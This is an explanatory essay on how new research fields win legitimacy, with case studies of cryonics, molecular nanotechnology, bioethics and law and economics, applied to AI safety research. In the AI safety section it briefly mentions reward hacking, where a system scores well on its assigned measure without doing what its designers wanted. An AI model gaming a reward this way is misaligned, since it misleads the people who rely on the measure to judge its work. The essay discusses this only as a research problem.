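# How Young Research Fields Build Legitimacy: Public Engagement, Government Outreach and the Case of AI Safety

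## What makes a research field legitimate, and in whose eyes?

A research field has legitimacy when an audience accepts that its aims, methods and members deserve serious attention. Established fields such as chemistry rarely have to justify their existence, but a new field has to win acceptance, usually from scientists in neighbouring subjects, the public, governments and funders all at once. These groups want different things, and what impresses one can put off another. AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, is in this position today.

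Most of the theory of legitimacy comes from the study of organisations. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, reviewed 1,299 publications and conference papers and defined legitimacy as "the perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system", given that system's rules, values, norms and definitions. Because legitimacy is perceived, observers can disagree about whether the same organisation has it. Deephouse and colleagues had firms, hospitals and charities in mind, but they expect much of the definition to apply to other things, and it fits research fields fairly well.

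Deephouse and colleagues distinguish legitimacy from reputation, which is how favourably people see something, and from status, which is honour and rank. Many university subjects are fully legitimate without being glamorous. An organisation can be in one of four states. It is "accepted" if people take it for granted, "proper" if someone has recently checked and approved it, "debated" if people openly disagree about it, and "illegitimate" if the general view is that it should change radically or close. Young fields mostly start out as debated. Following earlier work by Hirsch and Andrews, Deephouse and colleagues divide the objections into performance challenges ("you have not found anything") and value challenges ("there is nothing here to find"). More results can answer a performance challenge, but they do much less against a value challenge, because the critic does not yet agree that they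 are results.

### Fields and communities

The word "field" has a loose sense and a strict one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use it loosely, for any recognisably cohesive group of researchers who inquire into a subject. They allow that some readers will want a stricter term for groups with more institutional recognition, such as their own departments. In the strict sense, an academic field is a scholarly community to which universities give lasting positions and the authority to judge its own members.

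Even without understanding the research, an outsider can check whether a field is established in universities. One check is whether universities advertise permanent posts in the subject or its researchers hold posts in something else. Another is who assesses those researchers for tenure (a permanent appointment, normally after years of probation). The university asks outside professors for an opinion, and they may work in the same subject or in a neighbouring one. A third is whether the field's professors supervise doctoral students who go on to posts where they can supervise students of their own. An informal community can have money, busy conferences and good results and still fail all of these checks, in which case its members have to make their academic careers by the standards of other fields.

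Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and how they judge each other's papers. They also affect who counts as an expert outside the university and who gets a place in political discussions. Academic standing therefore matters even to people who care only about policy.

Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge or shape a field through grants, training, conferences, journals and posts. For AI safety, *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, similarly defines it as efforts at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" an intellectual community. But growth alone does not bring legitimacy. *Legitimating Nascent Collective Identities* (Wry, Lounsbury and Glynn, 2011) argues that outsiders accept a new group more readily when its members give a consistent account of what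 the group is for and what it does. New members make the group look real, but they also bring their own accounts, which can make the group's purpose less clear. Early car makers agreed that their purpose was to provide motorised transport but disagreed about how a car should be powered, steered and stopped, and outsiders stayed unsure about the industry until it had standards. The paper uses such cases to illustrate its theory, not to test it. The management scholars Hambrick and Chen have a model specifically for academic fields, in which a new community seeks admission to the establishment rather than trying to overturn it.

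Established scientists try to define who and what counts as science, and to keep others out. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) called these efforts boundary work. He examined how they help scientists gain authority, careers, public money and freedom from political interference, whereas philosophers had long looked for the essential feature that separates science from everything else.

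Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a scientist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall described science as practical and empirical when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical, and a form of high culture that needed no practical use, when he contrasted it with engineering. In Gieryn's account, if science was merely useful, Gladstone's government could answer that industry would pay for it, and Oxford and Cambridge were more likely to want a discipline of the mind than a way to make money. Gieryn doesn't think Tyndall was being dishonest, since science has both sides. By 1914 civil research received £2 million of public money, 3.6 per cent of all civil spending. Gieryn says only that the campaign "seems" to have helped, and a single history could not support a much stronger claim.

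### Four audiences

Scientists in neighbouring subjects control most of what turns a community into an academic field. They sit on appointment committees, review papers and grant applications, and decide which topics get a session at major conferences. They can reject newcomers at each of these points without having to give a reason the newcomers would accept.

The public can give a new field attention, recruits, donations and eventually votes, though it cannot appoint professors. Journalists matter because the media both reflect and shape public opinion, as Deephouse and colleagues note. A new field inside a university also starts with some of the trust that the public already has in scientists. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists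 act in the public's interest. Researchers who work outside universities, without the usual credentials and peer review, have a weaker claim to that confidence.

Governments can fund research and call researchers as witnesses. Unlike other audiences, they can also force a company to hand over information or write a field's recommendations into law. But they can interfere with research too. In Gieryn's account, one purpose of boundary work is to keep politicians at a distance from research, which is harder for a field that has asked the state for help.

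Funders mostly give a field time, since a private donor can keep a community going for years while scientists and officials ignore it. Transformer, whose main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the foundation has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups that work on the effects of advanced AI. Such funding may also make other audiences wonder how independent the researchers are.

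Gieryn also describes how these audiences disagreed about phrenology. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. In Edinburgh their leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820, and he told lecture audiences to look at nature and judge for themselves. One of his critics, the philosopher William Hamilton, saw no use in putting technical questions to an untrained public, and challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and Combe failed to get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Yet he successfully lobbied, on phrenological grounds, for rehabilitation programmes in prisons.

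Combe's popularity was only one reason he failed. He held that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, governed sexual activity and was larger in men. Hamilton's experiments apparently showed the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists also had their own posts and reputations to protect, and Combe's popular following gave them one more argument against him.

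### Informing, consulting and advocating

Public engagement is any organised contact between researchers and the public, and covers activities with quite different aims. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) sorts these activities by the direction in which information flows. In public communication, the organisers give information to the public. In consultation, the public gives information to the organisers at their request. In participation, information goes both ways, and either side may change its mind. Britain's National Co-ordinating Centre for Public Engagement (NCCPE) uses the term more narrowly in *About engagement*, counting only two-way contact, which would exclude a lecture with no questions at the end.

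Advocacy means publicly arguing for a particular policy or action. It is defined by the content of the message, not by whether information flows to or from the public. Suppose a researcher finds that an AI model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a thousand. Publishing the figure informs the public. Asking a panel of citizens what rate they would tolerate is consultation. Calling for a law that keeps the model off the market is advocacy. People confuse them partly because all three could happen at one event, but the evidence behind the figure does not by itself support the law. To argue for the law, the researcher also needs a view about what risk is acceptable and whether the law would work.

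The same distinction applies to government outreach, which is contact with legislators, ministers or officials to inform or change policy. A briefing can report findings without recommending a policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) was written for governments, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no specific policy recommendations. Such a document is still not neutral in every respect, because someone has to choose its subject. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left those topics to others and narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems.

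### AI safety research

AI safety research studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, though researchers dispute whether the name covers every harm or mainly catastrophic ones. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities, while others study what happens inside a model or work on alignment, the problem of making a system's goals and behaviour fit human intentions. The worry is older than the field. In a 1960 essay cited in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the research from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future), to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that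 set out five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its assigned measure without doing what its designers wanted. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also dates the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems into practical use.

AI safety began as an informal community, and much of that community remains. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold it together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety is clearly a field in their loose sense. It fits the strict sense less well. Transformer reports that companies and non-profits increasingly do the work, and quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very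 fringe".

AI safety has difficulty with neighbouring scientists partly because it has to support a different kind of claim. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that safety research has to show that a system will not do something, even when somebody tries to make it, whereas most AI research shows that a system can do something. A score of 99.9 per cent would be excellent in most of AI, but a safety researcher wants to know what happens in the other 0.1 per cent of cases. Navaie argues that this calls for stricter checking than is usual in AI, and finds little sign of it so far. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. The figure is rough, because one person coded only ten papers, and the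 true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

AI safety also pushes researchers towards governments and the public earlier than most subjects would. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons. One is that developers keep much of the evidence to themselves, including what data they used and what went wrong in internal tests. They also have stronger models in-house than the ones they release. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so outsiders cannot build their own to check a claim. An astronomer can check a colleague's result with another telescope, but a safety researcher outside the companies may need a company's permission, or a law. Another reason is that many harms fall on people who neither made the system nor chose to use it, such as the victims of faked intimate images, and companies have weaker reasons to prevent harms that they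 do not bear.

Time is also short, because the best models improve from month to month while a major law usually takes years. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, and governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed. Researchers face a similar dilemma. If they wait until scientists in neighbouring fields accept their methods, their findings may reach legislators too late to be useful, but if they go to legislators early, they bring findings that other scientists still dispute. Many in the field expect the decisive years to come soon, which makes waiting for academic acceptance less appealing. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time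 to stand around writing papers.

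## How do new fields win acceptance from established ones?

Researchers who want academic acceptance must get it from people who already hold university posts and are free to refuse. Most social movements can apply pressure, for example by striking or blocking a road, but scholars have no comparable way to make a university value their papers. *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements* (Hambrick and Chen, 2008) builds a model around this difference. Many scholars had already written early histories of individual fields, but they generally didn't offer propositions that could be tested on other fields.

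Hambrick and Chen's model builds on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that a young discipline goes through two phases. The discipline first sets itself apart from the subjects it grew out of, then seeks recognition as an institution. Hambrick and Chen call these phases differentiation and legitimacy building, and add mobilization, which they take from the study of social movements. Even a good argument for a new subject achieves little until enough people organise around it.

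### Differentiation, mobilization and legitimacy

Differentiation is the claim that an important set of problems lies outside what existing fields study. Hambrick and Chen propose that the better a community can support this claim, the more likely it is to become a field. Nobody will pay for posts to study problems that seem unimportant, and if an existing department could handle the problems, a dean will probably just hire one more person there.

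The model divides mobilization into three parts and predicts that each improves a community's chances of acceptance. The first is political opportunity, meaning conditions in the surrounding institutions that favour newcomers, such as growing budgets or a new demand for teaching. A community can use these conditions but can rarely create them. The second is shared interests. People put more work into a new field when its recognition would also help them personally, for instance when they come up for promotion. The third is social infrastructure, meaning the meetings, associations and journals where members find each other, and a core of active people who know one another well.

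The remaining propositions concern legitimacy building, which Hambrick and Chen expect both persuasion and emulation to help. Persuasion means arguing to established scholars that the subject is worthwhile and that its researchers are good at studying it. Emulation means adopting the methods, style and standards of respected neighbouring fields. For example, a sceptical economist on an appointment committee may not care about the new subject but can still recognise a careful statistical analysis.

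Emulation is hard to combine with differentiation, because the more a community's papers resemble those of its neighbours, the easier it is to question why it should be separate. One way round this, following Merton's order, is to stress difference early, while the community has few members and little to lose, and conformity later, when it wants permanent posts. But the order leaves the timing of the switch open. A community may end up as a topic within another field's department if it conforms too soon, or get a reputation for eccentricity if it waits too long.

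### The rise of strategic management

Hambrick and Chen drew their propositions from one case, strategic management, which studies how the people in charge of a company choose its direction. In the 1960s business schools mainly taught the subject, under the name of business policy, and professors did much less research on it. In 1969 the body that accredits American business schools began to require teaching in business policy, so schools needed people who could teach it, regardless of what their economists and psychologists thought of the subject.

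The business policy course was more secure than the jobs of the people who taught it. Universities denied some of them tenure, and the rest could see that they risked the same as long as people from other subjects judged their work. This gave them a shared interest in organising. In 1979 the subject took the name strategic management, which sounds more like a research field than "business policy" does, and in 1980 it got its own journal.

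A journal helps a young field, but it is an imperfect measure of acceptance because the field's own members decide what it publishes. The outcomes of later tenure cases would be better evidence, since outsiders help decide them.

The order of events also allows a simpler explanation. The accreditation rule came ten years before the new name and eleven years before the journal. Perhaps any subject that every accredited business school had to teach would eventually have become a field, with or without good organisers. Hambrick and Chen's model includes political opportunity as a factor, but it doesn't weight its factors, so it can't show how much the rule contributed. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to copy the professors' success without such a rule.

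Two other management subjects, international business and social issues in management, help show what a field needs to differentiate itself. International business might struggle because marketing, finance and strategy all have an international side, and each department can hire somebody to study it without conceding that international business is a separate subject. Social issues in management, which studies what companies owe to society, has a more distinctive question. But a business school may agree that the question is important and still think that philosophers or lawyers should answer it.

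Examples like these illustrate the model but do not test it. Hambrick and Chen are management scholars who already knew that strategic management had succeeded when they looked for the reasons. Knowing how a field turned out makes it easy to find a matching explanation in its past, such as a well-connected core if it succeeded or a weak claim to be different if it struggled. A fairer test would score several dozen communities before anyone knew whether they would succeed, then check the outcomes about twenty years later, but nobody seems to have done this.

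Research on co-authorship supports one part of the model. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) examined networks from several young fields, in which two researchers are linked if they have published together. Early in a field's development, separate clusters tend to join up in a fairly abrupt change that resembles percolation, the point at which wet patches in a porous material connect and water can run through. According to the paper, shared subject matter and techniques, reinforced by specialised conferences and journals, hold the researchers together at this stage. The pattern looked similar in fields of very different sizes, including nanotechnology and its subspecialty, carbon nanotubes.

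That fits Hambrick and Chen's proposal about social infrastructure, but it doesn't show that conferences cause fields to form, because researchers who already have a lot in common are also more likely to hold conferences. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021), which analyses 1.5 million preprints in 175 research fields, finds that small interdisciplinary teams combine ideas from distant subjects in a field's early phase, while large specialised teams become typical later. A young field's first members therefore often belong to several disciplines, which makes emulation harder because those disciplines may have different standards for good work.

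### Insiders and outsiders

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, put more stress on leaders than Hambrick and Chen, who say more about what a new community should do. Frickel and Gross define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. This covers more than new fields, since it includes efforts that only bring a new theory or method into an existing field. They illustrate their argument with both failed and successful movements.

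Three of their four propositions resemble parts of Hambrick and Chen's model. Movements do better when they have access to resources such as jobs, funding and prestige. They also do better when members can spend time with possible recruits in places such as laboratories, conferences and university departments. Finally, they depend on presenting their ideas in a way that connects with what other scholars already care about.

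The other, more distinctive proposition is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies in their subject. Working against the mainstream is risky, and a famous professor with tenure is better placed to take that risk than a doctoral student, and can also find jobs for followers. On this view, a young community should worry less about its slogans and more about whether any leading scholars in neighbouring subjects share its complaint.

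*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on the philosophy of social science, objects that Frickel and Gross offer less than the "general theory" their title announces. They list conditions that make success more or less likely, but say little about how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. The same criticism applies to Hambrick and Chen, though perhaps with less force because they follow one case in detail. The essay does credit Frickel and Gross with sketching some mechanisms. One is the arrival of people whom a field had previously left out, such as the women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom did not fit their experience.

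In *Thinking Outside the Master's House*, the sociologist Arthur (2009) studied cases of this kind and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about leadership. She argues that many new disciplines come from "new knowledge movements", in which political and intellectual outsiders confront the university, rather than from an intellectual elite. Her evidence is two narratives, of women's studies and Asian American studies in the United States, drawn from existing histories and the writings of scholar-activists. Because both subjects got into universities, these cases can show that confrontation sometimes works, but not how often it fails.

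Frickel regards Arthur's work as an extension of the theory, not a refutation. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, he also pointed out that American universities created degree programmes in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies around the same time, in the 1970s. This was shortly after a large wave of political protest, which may have been a large part of the reason universities created them. If so, a community that copied the confrontation in a calmer decade might gain nothing. Frickel wanted to find out whether new fields come in waves as protests do, but he did not yet have a systematic way to identify and count new fields.

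The two theories may describe different routes to acceptance. Student protests put pressure on a university's administrators, who can create a programme without the economists' approval. But confrontation is more likely to harden opposition among scholars in neighbouring subjects than to win their acceptance. A community that enters the university through protest can therefore end up with posts and students but little standing among its colleagues. The professors of business policy do not fit neatly into either theory, since they had jobs but little prestige within the university.

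### New methods as a cause of new fields

In all these theories, the champions of new research have to persuade others to accept it. Frickel told Muehlhauser that it was a common but "largely mistaken belief that science is driven by the best new ideas", and that the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. He thought new ideas were necessary but did not explain success. His example was climate science, where good data did not protect researchers from an organised opposition, and they had to become better organised themselves.

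By contrast, Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields across science and found that they consistently began with a new method or tool. Particle detectors made high-energy physics possible, for example, and microscopy techniques led to neuroscience. About a quarter of the fields are themselves the new method, as with x-ray crystallography and econometrics. New statistical techniques, x-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each opened up more than ten fields. Krauss says the fields do not have particular theories, large teams, more funding or luck in common. He concludes that how fast scientists open new areas depends mainly on how fast they create new tools.

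If new methods help fields succeed, a group that wants to found a field should perhaps spend less time on conferences and more on instruments. Krauss's sample is far larger than any in the sociological work, but it starts from science's major fields, which all succeeded. Testing whether a new method brings success would require looking at methods that led nowhere, such as phrenology's, which anyone could learn. Almost all research also uses some technique that was once new, so one risks finding a new tool in the history of any field.

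Krauss explains how a field becomes possible, while Hambrick and Chen explain how an existing community gets into the university. If microscopes made more than ten fields possible, the microscope alone can't explain why researchers formed those fields and not others, or why some of them got departments sooner. Strategic management is also hard to fit into his account, because it's difficult to name the instrument that started it. A reasonable guess is that social strategy matters less where a new tool produces results that nobody can dispute, and more where the results depend on judgement. An astronomer with a better telescope can invite sceptics to look through it, but a professor of business policy had no similar demonstration to offer.

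### Ten technology fields

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment considered both technical and social factors in a study of ten fields that each aimed to develop a technology, such as fusion power, quantum computing or RNA vaccines. Snodin was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. The two researchers asked when each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and people without relying on a particular small group, and judged that eight of the ten had done so. This measure is close enough to academic acceptance to be useful, though the two are not the same.

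For each field, they recorded whether each of 29 factors was present each year, ranging from "early prototypes exist" to "prestigious advocate". Fields with fewer than about 13 factors were unlikely to become self-sustaining the following year, while those with more than 20 had a good chance. Snodin takes this as some evidence against the idea that one well-chosen intervention can make a field. This agrees with Hambrick and Chen's model, which also requires a combination of conditions.

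In all eight successful fields, the first prototypes appeared after somebody first explored the technology and before the field became self-sustaining. In seven of them, the same period also brought the first practical designs, the first well-connected network of researchers and the first substantial funding from sources that would accept failure. Snodin points out that a self-sustaining field has networks and funding almost by definition, so the networks may be only weak support for Hambrick and Chen. Funding alone was not enough, because the two unsuccessful fields had received it for a decade or more.

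Most of the successful fields had no prestigious advocate when they became self-sustaining. This counts somewhat against Frickel and Gross, although their proposition is about how movements begin, not how they finish. Quantum computing shows how this finding and their proposition could both be true. A talk by the physicist Richard Feynman in the 1980s probably helped, but the field stayed small. Shor's algorithm, which would let a quantum computer break common forms of encryption, appeared in 1994, and two years later the American government publicly invited research proposals.

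The successful fields differed from the unsuccessful ones in two ways. All eight successful fields had prototypes and faced no resistance from mainstream scientists when they became self-sustaining. The two unsuccessful fields lacked prototypes and met resistance from mainstream scientists. They were atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that aims to build objects atom by atom, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme to reverse human ageing.

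This is thin evidence that a new field must not antagonise its neighbours. If a factor is missing from exactly two of ten fields, there is about a 1 in 45 chance that those two will happen to be the failures, and Snodin and Kinniment examined 29 factors. Two such matches are harder to put down to chance, but these two are probably linked. Scientists find it easier to dismiss a technology when nobody has built any part of it, so the missing prototypes may have caused the resistance. Snodin adds that the two researchers probably chose these failures because they moved in futurist circles, where very ambitious and controversial projects are common.

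The data are also rough. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field and relied heavily on Wikipedia and web searches. The same person recorded a field's factors and decided when it had become self-sustaining, and may have favored years in which several factors changed at once. Snodin checked for this and found that the number of factors in a given year predicted suspiciously well whether that year had been chosen. He thought real turning points such as Shor's algorithm might explain some of this, but he was not fully reassured.

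The short histories in Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, which they call speculative, mostly support the view that results matter more than presentation. In their account, RNA vaccine research stalled in the mid-1990s because the injections had deadly side effects in animals, and funders came to see it as a dead end. Two scientists worked on the problem for about a decade, and interest returned after they found a way in 2005 to avoid the inflammation the injections caused. Better persuasion before then would probably not have revived interest. In DNA nanotechnology, Ned Seeman worked largely alone for twenty years until the tools were good enough to attract other groups. Artificial intelligence depended more on organising, because its turning point was the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where many of the researchers first met and agreed on their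 aims.

The eight fields took between 5 and 63 years to become self-sustaining. The median, 18 years, is longer than many AI safety researchers think they have. Most of the fields became self-sustaining without the general public knowing much about the technology, and several without much government interest either. The main exception is lab-grown meat, the slowest field. Snodin and Kinniment date its success to 2013, when its researchers presented a hamburger at a televised tasting paid for by the Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

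## What happened to young fields that sought the public or the state early?

Other young fields looked to the public or the state for support much earlier. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology turned to popular audiences, while bioethics and the law and economics movement turned to officials and judges. In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to propose restrictions on their own experiments.

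In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) compared several of these histories for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He suggested that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have stunted their own growth by seeking publicity before they had done much scientific work. If he is right, a young field should get technical results before it talks to the public, though the histories support that advice less clearly than one might expect.

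### Cryonics

Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that doctors in the far future can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and half a century later companies such as Alcor had preserved only about 250 people.

Early advocates wrote for the general public and got plenty of media attention, though they had done little laboratory work. They were also dismissive of mainstream cryobiology, the study of how cold affects living things, which was theField most likely to supply them with recruits and grants. In Muehlhauser's account, many cryobiologists resented that an idea with no compelling evidence got more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money.

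The cryobiologists responded with unusually thorough boundary work of the kind Gieryn described. According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, they repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, and stopped only when the cryonicists threatened to sue. Their professional societies changed the bylaws to keep new cryonicists out, and passed over existing members with links to cryonics or asked them to resign. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. They urged California's regulator of funeral directors to shut the cryonicists down. Darwin was a party to this quarrel, as Muehlhauser points out, and a cryobiologist might tell it differently.

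### Molecular nanotechnology

The quarrel in molecular nanotechnology was over a great deal of public money. Snodin and Kinniment, who called the field atomically precise manufacturing, classed it as a failure. Its founder, Eric Drexler, proposed "assemblers", machines that would build objects by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. He made the idea famous in 1986 with a popular book, *Engines of Creation*. In it he promised pollution-free manufacturing, something close to immortality and the colonisation of the solar system, but warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

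Drexler had published a paper on the idea in a scientific journal in 1981, before the publicity. But his detailed technical case came only in 1991 and 1992, in an MIT doctorate and the book *Nanosystems*, when many chemists had presumably made up their minds.

Richard Smalley, a chemist who later won a Nobel prize, read Drexler's popular book in 1991 and said it started his own work in nanotechnology. He became both a leading campaigner for a national research programme and Drexler's best-known critic.

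The Clinton administration announced that programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in January 2000. The White House asked for an extra $227 million for nanotechnology research, an increase of 84 per cent (*President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative*, 2000). A 2003 law only gave the existing programme a statutory basis, though Muehlhauser dates the initiative to that year and credits it to President George W. Bush. By then most of what scientists called nanotechnology was chemistry and materials science, and Drexler had started to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

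In 2003 Drexler's supporters nearly got Congress to require a study of molecular manufacturing. In April Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to prepare society for such technologies, told the House Science Committee that the technical community should study what was feasible. The House bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, required a study of whether molecular manufacturing could work, how long it might take and what research it would need. It passed the House in May by 405 votes to 19. The final *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. But it required a study only of "molecular self-assembly", the tendency of some molecules to arrange themselves into structures. Manufacturers were already using self-assembly.

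A 2004 essay in The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, blamed the change on the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented mainstream nanotechnology companies. An Alliance official had admitted to a reporter that the group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, said in remarks reprinted by the Foresight Institute that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

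Two days before the act became law, a chemists' magazine printed letters between Drexler and Smalley, with an introduction by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, do precise chemistry without them. Smalley accepted this, but objected that the enzymes we know about work in water, which would rule out making steel, silicon crystals and most of the other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes to bring molecules together, and referred readers to the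 calculations in *Nanosystems*. Smalley called this "a pretend world where atoms go where you want". He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but rarely the intended one.

Smalley's objection was partly what Deephouse calls a performance challenge. A working device could have answered it, but Drexler had only calculations. Smalley closed by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children", after reading school essays in which pupils worried about self-replicating robots. Baum reports that Smalley thought such speculation threatened public support for nanotechnology. By then Drexler's warnings had reached a wide audience through a 2000 magazine essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a 2002 novel by Michael Crichton. So chemists had a reason, largely unrelated to who published first, to keep Drexler at a distance. They had a large public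 programme to protect, and he was telling the public that nanotechnology might be catastrophic.

Drexler's ideas eventually received an official assessment in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Its committee found self-assembly feasible, as expected, and chose to consider more ambitious manufacturing as well. It took the proponents' technical arguments seriously, but saw a wide gap between current research and the popular picture of machines that cheaply build computers or houses from molecules. To be practical at that scale, the machines would have to make very few errors, work very fast and waste almost no energy. The Foresight Institute, in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, welcomed the committee's interest in "proof-of-principle studies". Significant funding did not follow, and Muehlhauser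 still described the field as neglected in 2017.

The New Atlantis essay defends Drexler's publicity by arguing that Congress would never have spent billions on stain-resistant trousers, and that politicians were paying for Drexler's vision even as the money went to his rivals. In November 2003, one congressman spoke in the House of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". But the initiative had begun nearly four years earlier, so the speech is weak evidence about why the funding started. If the essay is right, the publicity helped nanotechnology as a whole but did little for the part that Drexler cared about.

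### Bioethics

Bioethicists won over the state before they won over doctors. For most of the twentieth century, Americans looked to doctors for answers about medical ethics, but the profession did little with this authority. The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser, writes that from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles for himself. Then new treatments such as heart transplants raised questions that medical skill could not answer. Scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left black men's syphilis untreated, also made it harder to trust doctors to regulate themselves. Most doctors still saw medical ethics as a distraction from treating patients.

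Theologians, philosophers and a few others began to work on these questions full-time, mostly on grants from private foundations and the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Hastings Center, founded in 1969, ran workshops, took visiting scholars and published what soon became the leading journal. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent a total of $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

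The money supported people who had already thought about the problems by the time officials sought advice. In the 1970s and 1980s, government commissions and courts had to decide questions about research on human subjects and the treatment of dying patients. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute was the main author of the Belmont Report, a government commission's principles for research on people. He also co-wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Medical schools had never required ethics courses, so there was no standard textbook, and teachers used this one when the schools began to require them.

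Bioethics then spread quickly. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds each, only 4.3 per cent had an ethics committee. A presidential commission published a model law for setting up such committees, and Baker puts the share at 60 per cent by 1985. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of hospital, so the real rise could have been less steep. In 1988 the body that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent. Teaching changed almost as fast. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent of schools did by 1984.

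Baker's best evidence that bioethicists filled a gap comes from Europe. Doctors there faced the same new technologies but had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Europe differs from America in other ways, such as how it pays for health care, but the comparison suggests that grants and institutes alone don't explain the American bioethicists' success. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he says this is hard to know. He thinks the funders did the obvious things and "got lucky".

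Bioethicists sought publicity and came into conflict with doctors. The Kennedy Institute produced television programmes alongside its encyclopedia and research library. Many doctors were annoyed that outsiders, often with a religious background and more cautious about new treatments than they were, were writing the rules of medicine. But the medical profession had no rival experts to offer, and commissions and courts already relied on the bioethicists.

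### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Under this approach, for example, someone is careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a missing fence will lead to a $50,000 injury, the expected loss is $500, so a landowner should put up a fence that costs $100 but not one that costs $1,000.

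Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, and its early scholars found a lot to publish. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Such ideas were ordinary in economics, so these scholars could borrow that established discipline's methods and some of its standing, which is emulation in Hambrick and Chen's sense.

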